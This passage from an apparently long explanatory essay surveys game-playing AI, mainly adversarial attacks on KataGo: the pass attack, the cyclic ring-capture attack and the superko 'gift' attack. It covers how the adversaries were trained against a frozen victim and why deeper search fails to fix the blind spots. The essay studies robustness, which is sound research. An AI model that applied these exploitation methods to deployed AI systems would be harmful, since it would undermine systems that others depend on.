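On the usual scale of +1 for a win and −1 for a defeat, these numbers double. Always playing paper would win an average of 250 points from the biased bot in 1,000 rounds, so the learner wins at least 203 on average with no prior knowledge of the bot. Against an opponent who knows the algorithm and remembers every past round, the learner loses at most 47 points on average, because some fixed action would at least have broken even against whatever the opponent played. The guarantee is weaker in short matches. Over 20 rounds, the same formula allows a regret of 0.17 a round (before doubling) instead of 0.023. The formula also compares the learner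 only with fixed choices among its own options, so the guarantee doesn't cover distinctions the learner doesn't make.

The randomness is essential because a learner that always plays the best response to its opponent's record is predictable. An opponent who knows the rule can work out the next move and beat it every round. That learner would lose 1,000 points, while multiplicative weights would lose at most 47. A less informed opponent can still play one way for a while to shape the learner's model and then switch, which Ganzfried and Sandholm call the "get-taught-and-exploited" problem.

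### Search that returns a mixture

Ordinary game search doesn't solve the problem of predictability in games with hidden information. An AlphaZero-style program usually plays the single move it explored most, but at equilibrium all the moves a player should mix have the same value. In the bluffing example, an opponent at equilibrium calls half the time, so bluffing with a hopeless hand averages $\frac{1}{2} \cdot 2 - \frac{1}{2} \cdot 2 = 0$ chips, the same as giving up. A program that picks one best move will therefore always bluff or never bluff, and either one costs half a chip. Searching deeper only confirms that the two values are equal and doesn't show that the right bluffing frequency is one half.

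The value of a move also depends on what the player would have done with other cards. Bluffing works only because the same player bets its strong hands too, so a program that searches from its actual hand alone leaves out the reason a bluff works. It has to solve jointly for every hand it might hold.

Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, describe a program called Obscuro that searches in this way. It plays Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares their own pieces can move to and win by capturing the king. On each turn Obscuro goes through the following steps:

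1. It keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has seen, usually up to a million, and draws a random sample of at most a few hundred.
2. It combines the sample with its calculations from the previous turn into a smaller game with hidden information. This includes positions that the opponent might believe are real, even if Obscuro knows they aren't.
3. It computes an approximate equilibrium of the smaller game with a regret-based algorithm from the same family as the one behind Cepheus.
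4. It extends the tree, mainly along lines that at least one side would play at this equilibrium, and evaluates new positions with the ordinary chess program Stockfish. It then solves the game again, and continues until its time runs out.
5. It draws its move at random from the computed mixture, limited to the three most probable moves. If it can't confirm that its new policy is at least as good as what it expected before the turn, it plays the single most probable move.

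Obscuro beat the top-ranked human 16–4, although that player had a night between the two days of the match to study the first ten games. It also won 97 of 100 games against players of varying strength and scored 85.1% over 1,000 games against the previous best program.

With the limit on randomness in the last step, Obscuro scored 70.2% against a copy of itself that could mix more freely. The limit probably helped by removing poor moves to which the computed mixtures gave some weight. But the copy wasn't trying to predict Obscuro's moves, so the match doesn't show how much more predictable the limit makes Obscuro.

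Ganzfried and Sandholm show in *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games* that solving only part of a game can, in some games, produce highly exploitable play. Suppose the first player in rock-paper-scissors secretly writes down a move and the second then answers. A solver that assumes the first player chooses each move a third of the time finds every answer equally good, so it may return "always rock", which loses every round to a first player who switches to paper. Obscuro reduces this danger by also reconsidering its own play in positions the opponent may consider possible. But it drops positions that both sides can rule out at several levels of reasoning about each other's knowledge, and Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that this isn't always sound in theory.

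*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) uses a lighter method for Stratego, a board game in which each side secretly arranges 40 pieces. Its program, Ataraxos, has one network that predicts the opponent's hidden pieces and another that proposes moves and estimates outcomes. The program plays out each candidate move under many predictions of the hidden pieces, shifts its move probabilities somewhat towards the moves with better results, and picks a move at random using the new probabilities. Training cost a few thousand dollars.

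Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss over three weeks. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him and had time between games to look for weaknesses. The researchers also found that training runs that reduced randomness too quickly improved fast at first, then stopped learning and often became easy to exploit.

A longer test comes from Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program by self-play for seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The player in the longer match had 256 games in which to find a pattern in the program's play.

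All three programs are hard for people to predict, but none of these matches measured exploitability. The older poker programs lost only small amounts to Cepheus, although a best response could have won many times more from them, and the same could be true of these three programs.

### Exploiting others safely

In 2011 Ganzfried and Sandholm concluded that no player could depart from equilibrium to exploit an opponent and still guarantee the value of the game, even by risking only past winnings. For example, a player who is 50 dollars ahead after 50 rounds of a fair game could accept an exploitability of 1 dollar a round for the next 50. Ganzfried and Sandholm pointed out that the winnings may be luck against an opponent who was playing an equilibrium all along.

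They later disproved their own claim. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, explain the solution that Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, found. The player risks only *gifts*, the amounts an opponent gives away through real mistakes, whatever the luck of the cards. An opponent can make a gift when its policy is not a best response to some equilibrium policy of the player's. One of their algorithms keeps a running total $k$, and in simplified form updates it after each round as

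$$k_{t+1} = k_t + u(\pi_t, \tau_t) - v^*$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the policy the player used, and $\tau_t$ is the most damaging opponent policy consistent with what the player saw. The player switches to a best response only when that response's exploitability is at most $k$.

Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because no move loses anything on average against a player who chooses each move a third of the time. So nobody can exploit even the biased bot without some risk. Now suppose the opponent has a fourth move, "concede", which always loses a point. If the opponent concedes once while the player is using equal thirds, the player receives a gift of one point. The player can then risk that point by playing paper for a round. Even if the opponent answers with scissors, the player's total is zero, which is the value of the game.

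Poker players make such gifts, for example by folding an unbeatable hand. But the method requires an exact equilibrium policy, and nobody has one for a game as large as no-limit hold'em. Jeary and Turrini therefore replace the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of whatever policy the player starts with. An imperfect program can then exploit mistakes without lowering its worst-case payoff, but any exploitability in the original policy remains. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, judges the effectiveness of opponent modelling in games with hidden information to be "quite limited" to date.

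## What do the strongest Go programs fail to see?

A perfect Go player could be completely predictable without being at a disadvantage, but KataGo is not perfect and badly misjudges certain positions. It can treat a doomed group of stones as safe, or end a game that it is about to lose, while estimating that it is almost certain to win. Wang and colleagues found such positions by training a second program, the *adversary*, solely to beat KataGo.

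### Training against a frozen program

The *victim* was the strongest KataGo network available at the time, and it stayed fixed throughout the attack. The adversary could run the victim on any position and read the output, but it had no access to the victim's weights. During games, the adversary could only place stones or pass. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has the same access.

KataGo learns by playing against itself, whereas the adversary learned by playing against the victim. The adversary trained only on positions from its own turns, because the goal was to exploit the victim's moves, not imitate them.

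The adversary also used a different tree search. Ordinary tree search models the opponent as choosing moves the same way as the searching program, which is wrong when the opponent is a different program with a known weakness. On the victim's turns, the adversary's search sampled moves from the probabilities given by the victim's network. On its own turns, it used the standard scoring method. If the victim's network ignores a certain threat 95% of the time, this search will rate the threat highly, even though a competent player would answer it and come out ahead.

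This method closely models a victim that plays straight from its policy head, but it underestimates one that also searches. A second version reran the victim's whole search at each of the victim's turns. This was more accurate but multiplied the computation by the victim's number of visits, so the researchers mostly used the first method.

The adversary's network had 6 blocks of layers and started from random weights, while the victim's had 40 blocks. A random player loses almost every game to KataGo, so it learns little about what works from wins and losses alone. The researchers therefore also trained the network on extra targets, such as which player ends up owning each point, which are informative even in a lost game. They also used a curriculum. For their main attack, the adversary first faced a weak snapshot from early in KataGo's training and moved on to a later one each time it won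 more than half its games. After 11 snapshots it had reached the full-strength network, and the researchers then raised the victim's search in steps from 1 visit to 131,072.

Training the attack took computing equivalent to about 2,200 days on a single V100, a data-centre graphics processor. KataGo's own training took at least 15,881 days on the same measure, so the attack used about 14% as much computing. It used less than 2% as many games, because each game against a victim that searches heavily takes a lot of computing. The small amount of training matters because a program that trained for longer than KataGo might win simply by being better at Go.

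### Winning by a pass

An earlier run that used much less compute produced the *pass attack*. This adversary took 20 GPU-days to train, or 0.13% of KataGo's training compute, and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search.

A game of Go ends when both players pass in turn. Human players then agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. KataGo trained mainly under variants of the Tromp-Taylor rules, a standard for computer play that has no such agreement. Every stone left on the board counts as alive, except for stones inside territory that an algorithm can prove safe. An empty area scores for a player only if it touches that player's stones alone.

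The adversary takes one corner for itself and scatters stones across the rest of the board, inside the victim's much larger territory. The victim has plenty of time to capture these hopeless stones, but until it does, the area around them scores nothing. The victim passes instead, apparently treating the game as won. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game, and wins because its corner scores more than the territory the victim can count.

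Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games, and the victim passed and lost in 247 of them. After its last move, the victim always estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5%, and it predicted a win by about 135 points on average. The next move ended the game, and the victim lost by an average of 86 points.

KataGo's loss is more than a dispute over scoring, even though most human players would call it the winner. KataGo receives the scoring rules as part of its input, and the researchers had switched off its optional features for human-style play. Under the rules in force, its estimate of the final score was still off by more than 200 points. A neural network can judge such positions accurately. On the adversary's second-to-last move, its small network predicted a win with 98.6% probability, and the adversary won 98.8% of the games.

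The mistake is also easy to provoke. A hand-written program that plays random legal moves as near the edge as possible won 45% of its games as White when the victim played without search. This strategy stopped working once the victim searched with 4 visits per move.

The researchers stopped the pass attack with a hard-coded rule that forbids KataGo to pass while it still has a legal move outside its own provably safe territory. With this rule, KataGo won all 1,600 test games against the pass adversary and played about as well as before against ordinary opponents. The rule restricts KataGo's choice of moves but does not correct the value head's wrong estimates.

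The rule also created a new weakness. In a *seki*, two opposing groups stand next to each other and whoever moves first there loses stones, so both players should leave the area alone. When nothing else remains to play, the correct move is to pass. The modified program can't pass, so it plays into the seki and loses its own stones. Another adversary, trained from a different starting point, learned to set up such positions. This adversary lost to the original KataGo, which was free to pass.

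### Capturing a ring

The researchers then ran the attack again on the victim with the passing rule, which produced the *cyclic attack*. This attack captures a *cyclic group*, a connected group of stones that closes into a ring around other stones. It won all 1,048 games against the modified victim without search and all 1,000 against the original. It still won most games when the victim used far more search than it needs to play at a superhuman level.

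A Go expert on the team went through one game in detail. The victim had Black and used 1,600 visits a move.

- **Moves 1 to 10.** White, the adversary, plays odd and inferior moves. Black's estimate of its winning chances passes 90% before move 10, and a strong human player in Black's place would also have a large advantage.
- **Move 20.** White begins a small, square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards the group is dead. White's other moves stay close to the edges, which leaves the centre to Black.
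- **Moves 74 to 188.** White gradually builds a wall around the black stones that enclose the small group. Black meanwhile joins those stones into a ring. The position now has three layers, with dead white stones in the middle, a black ring around them and a white wall outside. Black could still rescue the ring with a simple move, one that a person who has played for a few months might find.
- **Move 189.** White closes the last way out, and the ring can no longer avoid capture.
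- **The remaining 109 moves.** Play continues, but Black has no way to make up the loss.

The expert suspects that White's low moves are part of the trap. Black becomes so strong in the centre that it ignores White's moves there, including the ones that build the wall. The trap also needs a large board. The adversary wins only at 12 by 12 or larger, the sizes on which it sets up rings.

About 40% of the way through training, the adversary was already beating the full-strength network when it played without search. It did this by attacking large groups that were short of liberties, most of which weren't rings. It surrounded them with single stones that the network could have captured on the next move, and the network kept failing to detect that the whole group was about to run out of liberties. The network alone therefore seems to misjudge the liberties of large groups in general. This early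 method won almost no games against a victim that searched, and the adversary shifted to attacking rings as training went on.

Even the finished adversary loses some games. The expert checked ten of these losses, and the adversary had built a ring or a near-ring in all of them. In four, it could have captured the ring but didn't. In the other six, Black broke through the wall or connected to another group, usually with moves that also made sense as routine tidying up by the side that was ahead.

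### Losing to a novice

The cyclic adversary is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points with Black and by 65.5 with White, and beat the pass adversary even more easily. For a month the team let the public play the cyclic adversary on KGS, an online Go server. After more than 2,300 games its rank was around 17 kyu, a novice's level. The adversary was at a slight disadvantage in these games because its search used KataGo's network to predict the human's replies. The researchers doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much, because the attack is less effective even against some other versions of KataGo.

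A person can also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based bot that was the strongest on KGS at the time. He won 14 of 15 games. He then gave the bot three, five and nine handicap stones, and won each time.

Pelrine's method follows the adversary's. He builds a group for the bot to surround, surrounds the resulting ring, and secures its capture before the bot reacts. He also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. In a game that began with nine black stones on the board, the bait was harder to set up because the bot had already surrounded that part of the board. White's wall was complete by move 141 but had many gaps, and the bot could easily have saved its stones or captured key parts of the wall. The bot did neither and resigned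 after move 227.

Pelrine needed only a general idea of which groups the program misjudges, and he could adapt to whatever it played. His success shows that the exploit doesn't require memorising a sequence of moves or querying the program's network during the game.

### Beating KataGo with ordinary strength

Beating KataGo by playing good Go is far harder. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match against it in Seoul 2–1, taking two handicap stones in every game. He resigned the first game after 245 moves, according to *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026) in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. He won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

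The Chinese newspaper Yangcheng Evening News reported the match terms in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin had five hours a game, and 30 seconds a move after that. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Shin's two handicap stones gave him a lead of about 17 points, which he aimed to keep. In the second game he chose a long corner sequence that settled a large area early, which left KataGo less room to catch up.

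Shin followed the same plan in the deciding game, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Guancha that draws on South Korea's Yonhap agency. He had said beforehand that he would avoid fights and secure territory. He attacked at move 80, built a large framework from the top of the board into the centre, and turned it into points. An evaluation at the start of that game had put his chance of winning at 99%, but such an estimate applies only if the leading player goes on to play about as well as the program. Shin had lost the first game with the same two-stone handicap.

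No known blind spot appears to have played a part. The press accounts mention no captured ring, no early pass and no trick with the repetition rule. Shin's plan was also close to the opposite of a ring attack, which needs a long fight around a large group. The accounts don't analyse every move, so KataGo may still have made a smaller misjudgement.

Shin needed two extra stones to win two games out of three, whereas Pelrine won after giving KataGo nine. The results aren't directly comparable, because the 2026 version of KataGo had years of further training, some of it on ring positions. Even so, the eleven-stone gap is too large to explain by the players' strength, especially since Shin is much stronger than Pelrine.

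### Counting liberties around a ring

David Wu, who created KataGo, attributes its trouble with rings to its *convolutional* network. Each layer updates its description of a point using only that point and the points right next to it, so information moves one step per layer. To count a long group's liberties, the network has to relay information along the group through many layers.

Wu suggests that the network learned to relay running totals. In a simple version, each stone adds its own liberties to the number it receives from its left and passes the sum to its right. It does the same in the other direction. A stone's estimate for the whole group is its own liberties plus the two numbers it receives.

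In a row of eight stones that each have one unshared liberty, the stone at the left end has received a 1 from its neighbour after one layer, so its estimate is 2. After seven layers it has received a 7, and its estimate is 8, which is correct. The fourth stone receives 3 from the left and 4 from the right, and adding its own liberty also gives 8. Further layers change nothing, because no liberties lie beyond the ends. The method also works for groups with branches, since each liberty can reach a given stone by only one route.

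If the two ends are joined to make a ring, the group still has eight liberties, but there is no longer an end where the totals stop growing. Each layer adds one liberty from each side, so after $t$ layers each stone's estimate is $1 + 2t$.

| Layers | Estimate at the end of the row | Estimate anywhere in the ring | True number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 7 | 8 | 15 | 8 |
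| 8 | 8 | 17 | 8 |
| 16 | 8 | 33 | 8 |

If the wall around this ring has ten liberties, the ring loses the capturing race no matter who moves first. An estimate of 33 makes the ring look completely safe, so a program that relied on this number would have no reason to defend it.

A trained network probably does something messier than this. To count correctly around a ring, it would have to track where each liberty came from, or which stones a running total had already passed through. That is harder to learn and takes up more of the network's capacity. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, cause no trouble because they appear constantly in training and a few layers can cover the whole shape. Wu has said he is more than 70% confident in the broad outline of this account.

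### What changes when the ring breaks

Wu tested the idea by editing positions that KataGo misjudged. In many of them, the misjudgement went away when he cut the ring but left the inner group surrounded. It made no difference whether the ring's liberties were on the outside or shared with the inner group. The trigger therefore seems to be the closed loop, not the surrounded group inside it.

Wang and colleagues similarly compared pairs of almost identical boards. In one pair, taken from a real game, they broke the ring by changing the colour of one stone. The change moved the score by at most one point and didn't affect the best next moves or which groups were alive, but many versions of KataGo's network evaluated the two boards very differently.

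The researchers then compared the network's internal activity on such pairs. Each layer they examined has 256 *channels*, and each channel is a grid with one number for every point on the board. Up to layer 25, the closed and broken rings produced fairly similar activity. In layer 26, two or three channels changed across the entire board. The same channels stood out in three different pairs of positions, though more faintly in a pair where the ring was in no real danger. They showed nothing unusual in a control pair, where the ring was already broken and the altered stone did not affect it. These channels also differed between this version of the network and a later one that had trained on ring positions.

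So the network responds to the closed ring itself, which fits Wu's account. But the comparison doesn't show that the channels hold a count of liberties. The researchers observed the channels without altering them, so they don't know whether changing their activity would correct the judgement. They also caution that layer 26 may only show the effects of an earlier mistake, because the versions with and without ring training start to differ clearly around layer 21.

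KataGo also misjudges some rings with one stone missing, including the ring in the annotated game. This fits the simple version of the account less well, because a total that passes only between touching stones would stop at the gap. The account can still work if the network treats stones that could easily connect as already connected, as strong players do, but this is an additional assumption.

### Is convolution to blame?

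If rings fool KataGo because information can only travel between neighbouring points, a network without that limit might not be fooled. Tseng and colleagues tested this with a *vision transformer*, an image-recognition design in which information can travel between any two points within a single layer. They trained a 16-layer version entirely through self-play. They estimated that it matched top human players when using 32,768 visits a move, and it won two of three games against professionals.

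The researchers then continued training the cyclic adversary against the transformer. Even with 65,536 visits a move, the transformer lost 78% of its games, again because the adversary captured its rings. This adversary tended to create crowded boards and small groups inside the ring. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11.

Convolution therefore can't be the whole cause, but the result doesn't rule out a faulty count. A transformer can compare distant points directly, yet it could still learn to add up liberties step by step if that worked in nearly all its training games. It might also misjudge rings for a different reason than convolutional networks do. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer would do better.

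Some results suggest that architecture does make some difference. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, a 2025 conference paper by Ju, Wu and colleagues, describes ResTNet, a network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. They compared a ten-block ResTNet containing three transformer blocks with a purely convolutional ten-block network. Both had learned from a million games between strong human players on an online server. Each network then played the original cyclic adversary 720 times, from 24 positions in which a ring was already on the board. The attack succeeded in 70.44% of games against the convolutional network and 23.91% against ResTNet.

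ResTNet was also better at another task that depends on distant stones. In a *ladder*, one player chases a group in a zigzag across the board, and a single stone on the far side can decide the outcome. A small classifier given ResTNet's internal activity correctly predicted whether the group would escape in 80% of cases, compared with 59% for the convolutional network.

The drop from 70% to 24% is large, but the adversary had trained only against KataGo. Retraining made a large difference against Tseng and colleagues' transformer, which lost only 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, even with just 512 visits a move, but 78% to the retrained one. Until someone trains an attacker against ResTNet itself, its resistance to ring attacks remains unknown.

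The attack still worked more than two times out of three against the purely convolutional network, which had never trained by self-play, so the vulnerability apparently doesn't require self-play. This is only moderate evidence, because the network was small, no stronger than early versions of KataGo, and each game started with the trap partly built. The network may have lost some of those games through general weakness.

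### Too rare to learn

Dangerous rings are also rare in both human and self-play games. Wu estimates that fewer than one game in a thousand has a large ring that isn't already safe for other reasons. In professional play, a notable case comes up only once every few years and usually gets reported in Go news.

Training adjusts a network to reduce its average error. If a shortcut for counting liberties gives the right answer in 999 games out of 1,000, a better method can improve predictions in only one of them, and that method takes up capacity the network could use elsewhere. Jehiel's player, who pools many situations and learns only their average, makes the largest errors in rare situations for the same reason.

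Self-play may also keep such positions rare. The same network plays both sides, so if it wrongly rates a ring as safe, it will also see little value in attacking it. The ring then survives to the end of the game, and the result seems to confirm the original rating. Tseng and colleagues also identify self-play as a likely remaining cause, because a program that plays only against itself may explore less.

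Wu found some direct evidence that the rarity of ring positions in training plays a role. After he started a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's training games with rings on the board, the network's evaluations of many such positions changed dramatically within two months.

But rarity doesn't explain why practice with ordinary capturing races fails to carry over to rings. A person who understands liberties can count them around a ring the first time they see one. The network apparently has no such general method and would have to learn rings case by case. Wu notes that ring positions vary enormously in the size of the ring, the eyes it contains, the state of the group inside and the number of liberties on each side. A few examples therefore cover only a small part of what the network would need to learn. Scarce data and a shortcut that fails on rings together explain the evidence better than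 either does alone.

### The gift

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't involve rings. They took an early version of the adversary that had not yet learned to build rings and trained it against the KataGo of late 2023. The new adversary won 91% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits a move, although deeper search defends against it better than against ring attacks. Training this adversary took 6% as much compute as training KataGo.

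This *gift attack* relies on *superko* rules, which prevent games from repeating endlessly. Positional superko forbids any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of stones. Situational superko forbids such a move only if the same player would be next to move as before.

The exchange at the centre of the attack takes three moves:

1. KataGo adds a stone next to one of its own, although the adversary can capture the pair.
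2. The adversary captures both stones by playing a single stone.
3. KataGo would now normally capture that single stone.

After the third move, the board would look the same as it did before the first, but with the other player to move. Situational superko therefore allows the recapture, but positional superko forbids it. The games used the positional rule, so KataGo lost two stones and could not take one back. The adversary arranges the surrounding stones so that this revives one of its own dead groups, which is disastrous for KataGo. KataGo would gain nothing from the exchange even if the rules allowed the recapture.

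KataGo's network has the information it needs to avoid the mistake. Its input includes the version of superko in force and marks any moves that the rule currently forbids. When Wu changed the superko setting for these positions, the network's raw predictions stayed the same, even though the setting decides whether the recapture is legal and can therefore reverse the result. This directly demonstrates a representational blind spot. As in the toy game with situations A and B, the network responds the same way to two situations that call for different moves.

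Wu's best guess is that the network has overgeneralised. The choice of superko rule makes no difference in well over 99.9% of positions. The shape the adversary builds is fairly common in ordinary games, where the moves usually come in a different order and the gift is harmless. This mistake involves no ring and plays out within two or three moves, so a miscount around a loop can't explain it. As in the ring attack, though, the network ignores a detail that had decided almost none of its training games.

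## Why does deeper search leave some misjudgements in place?

With unlimited search, KataGo would never fall for a ring attack, because it could follow every sequence of moves to the end of the game and determine the result from the rules, but practical amounts of search fall far short of this. Wang and colleagues took five games that their adversary had won against KataGo at a million visits per move. They returned to KataGo's last chance to win each game and gave it a billion visits to find a correct move. It chose a losing move in all five. A billion visits is roughly a hundred times what programs typically use in tournaments against each other.

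The pass attack, by contrast, beats KataGo almost every time when KataGo plays without search, but it no longer works once KataGo uses 32 visits. Both attacks exploit errors in the same network, so the difference must come from how search uses the network's outputs.

### One network judges every line

Search replaces a single evaluation of the current position with many evaluations of later positions. This helps if the errors are independent. Suppose a search averages 100 evaluations, on a scale from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, and each is typically off by 0.2 in a random direction. The errors mostly cancel, and the average is typically off by $0.2/\sqrt{100} = 0.02$. But if all 100 evaluations are too high by 0.2, the average is also too high by 0.2, and adding more evaluations with the same error would not change it.

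Real errors are a mixture. If each evaluation has a shared error $b$ and an independent error of typical size $s$, the average of $n$ evaluations has a typical error of

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}}$$

With $b = 0.1$ and $s = 0.17$, a single evaluation is off by about 0.2. The average of 100 is off by 0.101, and the average of 10,000 by 0.100. Nearly all the reduction in error comes from the first hundred evaluations.

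Ring positions produce shared errors because a move elsewhere on the board doesn't change the ring. Most positions in KataGo's search tree therefore contain the same ring, and the network misjudges it each time. In the games Wang and colleagues examined, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

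KataGo also averages the network's move probabilities for the current position over rotated and reflected copies of the board. This smooths out errors that depend on the board's orientation, but it does not correct the misjudgement of rings, because a ring is still a ring in every copy.

### In Go, a distant error counts in full

In many planning problems, looking further ahead shrinks an evaluator's error even if the error is shared. These problems *discount* the future by multiplying a reward that arrives one step later by a factor $\gamma$ below 1, a reward two steps later by $\gamma^2$, and so on. A search that looks $d$ moves ahead adds up the actual rewards $r_1, \dots, r_d$ along the way and uses the evaluator $\hat V$ only for what comes afterwards:

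$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{d-1} r_d + \gamma^d\, \hat V(s_d)$$

Only the last term can be wrong, so if the evaluator is never off by more than $\varepsilon$, the whole estimate is off by at most $\gamma^d \varepsilon$. This bound still holds when the search picks the best move at each step, because if no option's value is off by more than a certain amount, the value of the best option isn't either. The same is true when an opponent picks the worst option for the player.

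With $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 0.2 shrinks to at most 0.07 after ten moves and 0.024 after twenty. Go's only reward is the result at the end of the game, and a win on move 300 counts as much as a win on move 100. So $\gamma = 1$, and the error can still be as large as 0.2 however deep the search goes, unless it reaches the end of the game.

The search only has to reach positions that the evaluator judges correctly, and these aren't always that far ahead. In a ring attack, they usually come after the capture, when the ring has left the board. A deeper search that stops short of them still relies on the same wrong judgement, made further down the tree.

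Wang and colleagues measured this distance in 50 games that the adversary won, counting the moves between KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture and the capture itself. The average was 6.4 moves when KataGo used 1,600 visits a move, and 8.4 when it used 10 million visits against a later version of the adversary. That version had trained against victims that searched more, and it had probably learned to favour positions in which the capture is further ahead.

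If each side has 200 legal moves a turn, there are about $2.6 \times 10^{18}$ sequences of eight moves, so a Go program can look that far ahead only along a few selected lines.

### The network also chooses where to look

The network's policy head does most of this selection, through the bonus that the search adds to each move's average value. In the standard rule, known as PUCT, the bonus for move $a$ is

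$$c \cdot P(a) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n(a)}$$

where $P(a)$ is the move's policy probability, $n(a)$ and $N$ count the visits to the move and to the position, and the constant $c$ sets how much the program explores.

Take $c = 1$, and suppose the only move that saves a ring has a policy probability of 0.001 and a value 0.5 below that of the program's favourite move. The favourite receives almost all the visits, so its own bonus is close to zero. The saving move gets its first visit when its bonus makes up the difference:

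$$0.001 \cdot \sqrt{N} = 0.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad N = 250{,}000$$

If that visit returns another poor evaluation, the move's bonus halves, and the search again goes a long time without trying the move. In general, the move's $k$-th visit comes after about $250{,}000\,k^2$ visits to the position.

| Visits to the saving move | Visits needed at the position |
|---|---|
| 1 | 250,000 |
| 2 | 1 million |
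| 10 | 25 million |
| 100 | 2.5 billion |

A single good evaluation could change this by raising the move's average, so the search would return to it sooner. But the network that misjudges the ring also produces the evaluations, so the early visits may not lead the search to explore the move further.

The search needs far more visits if a line contains two such moves. Suppose the second becomes available only after the first and a forced reply. The second move gets its first visit once the first has received 250,000 visits, which takes $250{,}000^3$, or about $1.6 \times 10^{16}$, visits to the original position. This is more than ten million times the billion visits that failed in the five test positions.

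The exact numbers depend on the program's settings. An untried move has no average, so the program has to assign it one. KataGo starts from the current position's average and subtracts a penalty, which grows with the total probability the policy gives to the moves already tried. With a penalty of 0.2 instead of the 0.5 in the example, the program would first try the move after 40,000 visits.

Training also ties the policy head's errors to those of the value head, because the policy head learns from the moves that search prefers. If the value head rates a ring as safe, a move that rescues the ring looks like a wasted turn, and the policy head learns to give that move a low probability.

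*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) shows how badly this kind of search can do in the worst case. It corrects a 2007 proof by Coquelin and Munos and extends it to AlphaZero's rule. In the paper's problem, a player chooses up to 20 times whether to stop or continue. Stopping at once gives a reward of 0.95, stopping one step later gives 0.90, and so on down to 0, but continuing all 20 times gives 1. Each result the search finds along the way makes continuing look worse, so it keeps going back to stopping early. With $c = 4$ and equal policy probabilities, the paper's lower bound is more than $10^{77}$ visits before the search first finds the reward of 1, whereas trying every sequence of 20 two-way choices takes about a million.

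This is a worst case designed to mislead the search. The bound also assumes that the search keeps returning to finished lines, so it wouldn't apply to a program that marked those lines as solved. A Go position can be far less extreme than this, but a ring attack has the same general structure, because the evaluations of the positions leading up to the capture steer the search in the wrong direction.

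### Horizons and traps in chess

Decades earlier, Berliner (1973) described a related problem in chess programs in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*. He called it the *horizon effect*, in which errors arise from the way a program's evaluator interacts with its rule for when to stop searching. ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* retells Berliner's example of a white bishop that Black's pawns are certain to capture. A person sees this immediately, but an early program might look only three half-moves ahead, where a half-move is one player's turn.

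Such a program can overlook the loss by delaying it. If White offers a pawn and Black has to respond, the capture of the bishop happens two half-moves later, beyond the program's search. The evaluator then counts the bishop as still on the board, so giving up a pawn scores better than losing a bishop. White may end up losing both. The computer scientist Tony Marsland, quoted on the Chessprogramming Wiki, described these as delaying moves that push an inevitable loss past the program's maximum search depth.

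KataGo's search has no fixed horizon. It looks a long way down the lines its network favours and barely enters others, and an attacker can exploit this. *Positional adversarial training*, a web page of annotated games from the research on KataGo's defences, describes how Pelrine beat a December 2023 version at 512 visits. In several failed attempts, KataGo had detected the danger to its ring in time. In the game he won, Pelrine threatened to cut off a valuable tail of stones with a move that also filled one of the ring's liberties. KataGo played elsewhere and lost the tail. It could still have saved the ring by capturing part of the group inside, but it played elsewhere again. The page suggests that the last threat has to look harmless to the ring. This one did, because capturing the tail was worthwhile in itself.

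Another problem is specific to searches that average their results. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, studied *traps*, positions where one bad move has given the opponent a forced win. A level-$k$ trap is one that an exhaustive search would detect by looking $k + 1$ half-moves ahead from the position before the bad move. They tested UCT, an older form of Monte Carlo tree search, on chess positions with traps. Their version judged positions by playing random moves to the end of the game. Values run from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win), so every trap move should be valued at −1.

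| Trap level | UCT's value for its best move | UCT's value for the trap move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

Each row comes from a single position, but the values at levels 5 and 7 barely distinguish a certain loss from the best move available. The researchers then started UCT inside the trap, so every pass went through it, with a budget of ten times as many positions as an exhaustive search needs. UCT found the forced win at level 3. For deeper traps its estimate generally stayed above −0.15, although some runs found the win at level 7. At that level, UCT spent nearly 95% of its time on positions beyond the point where the win was already available.

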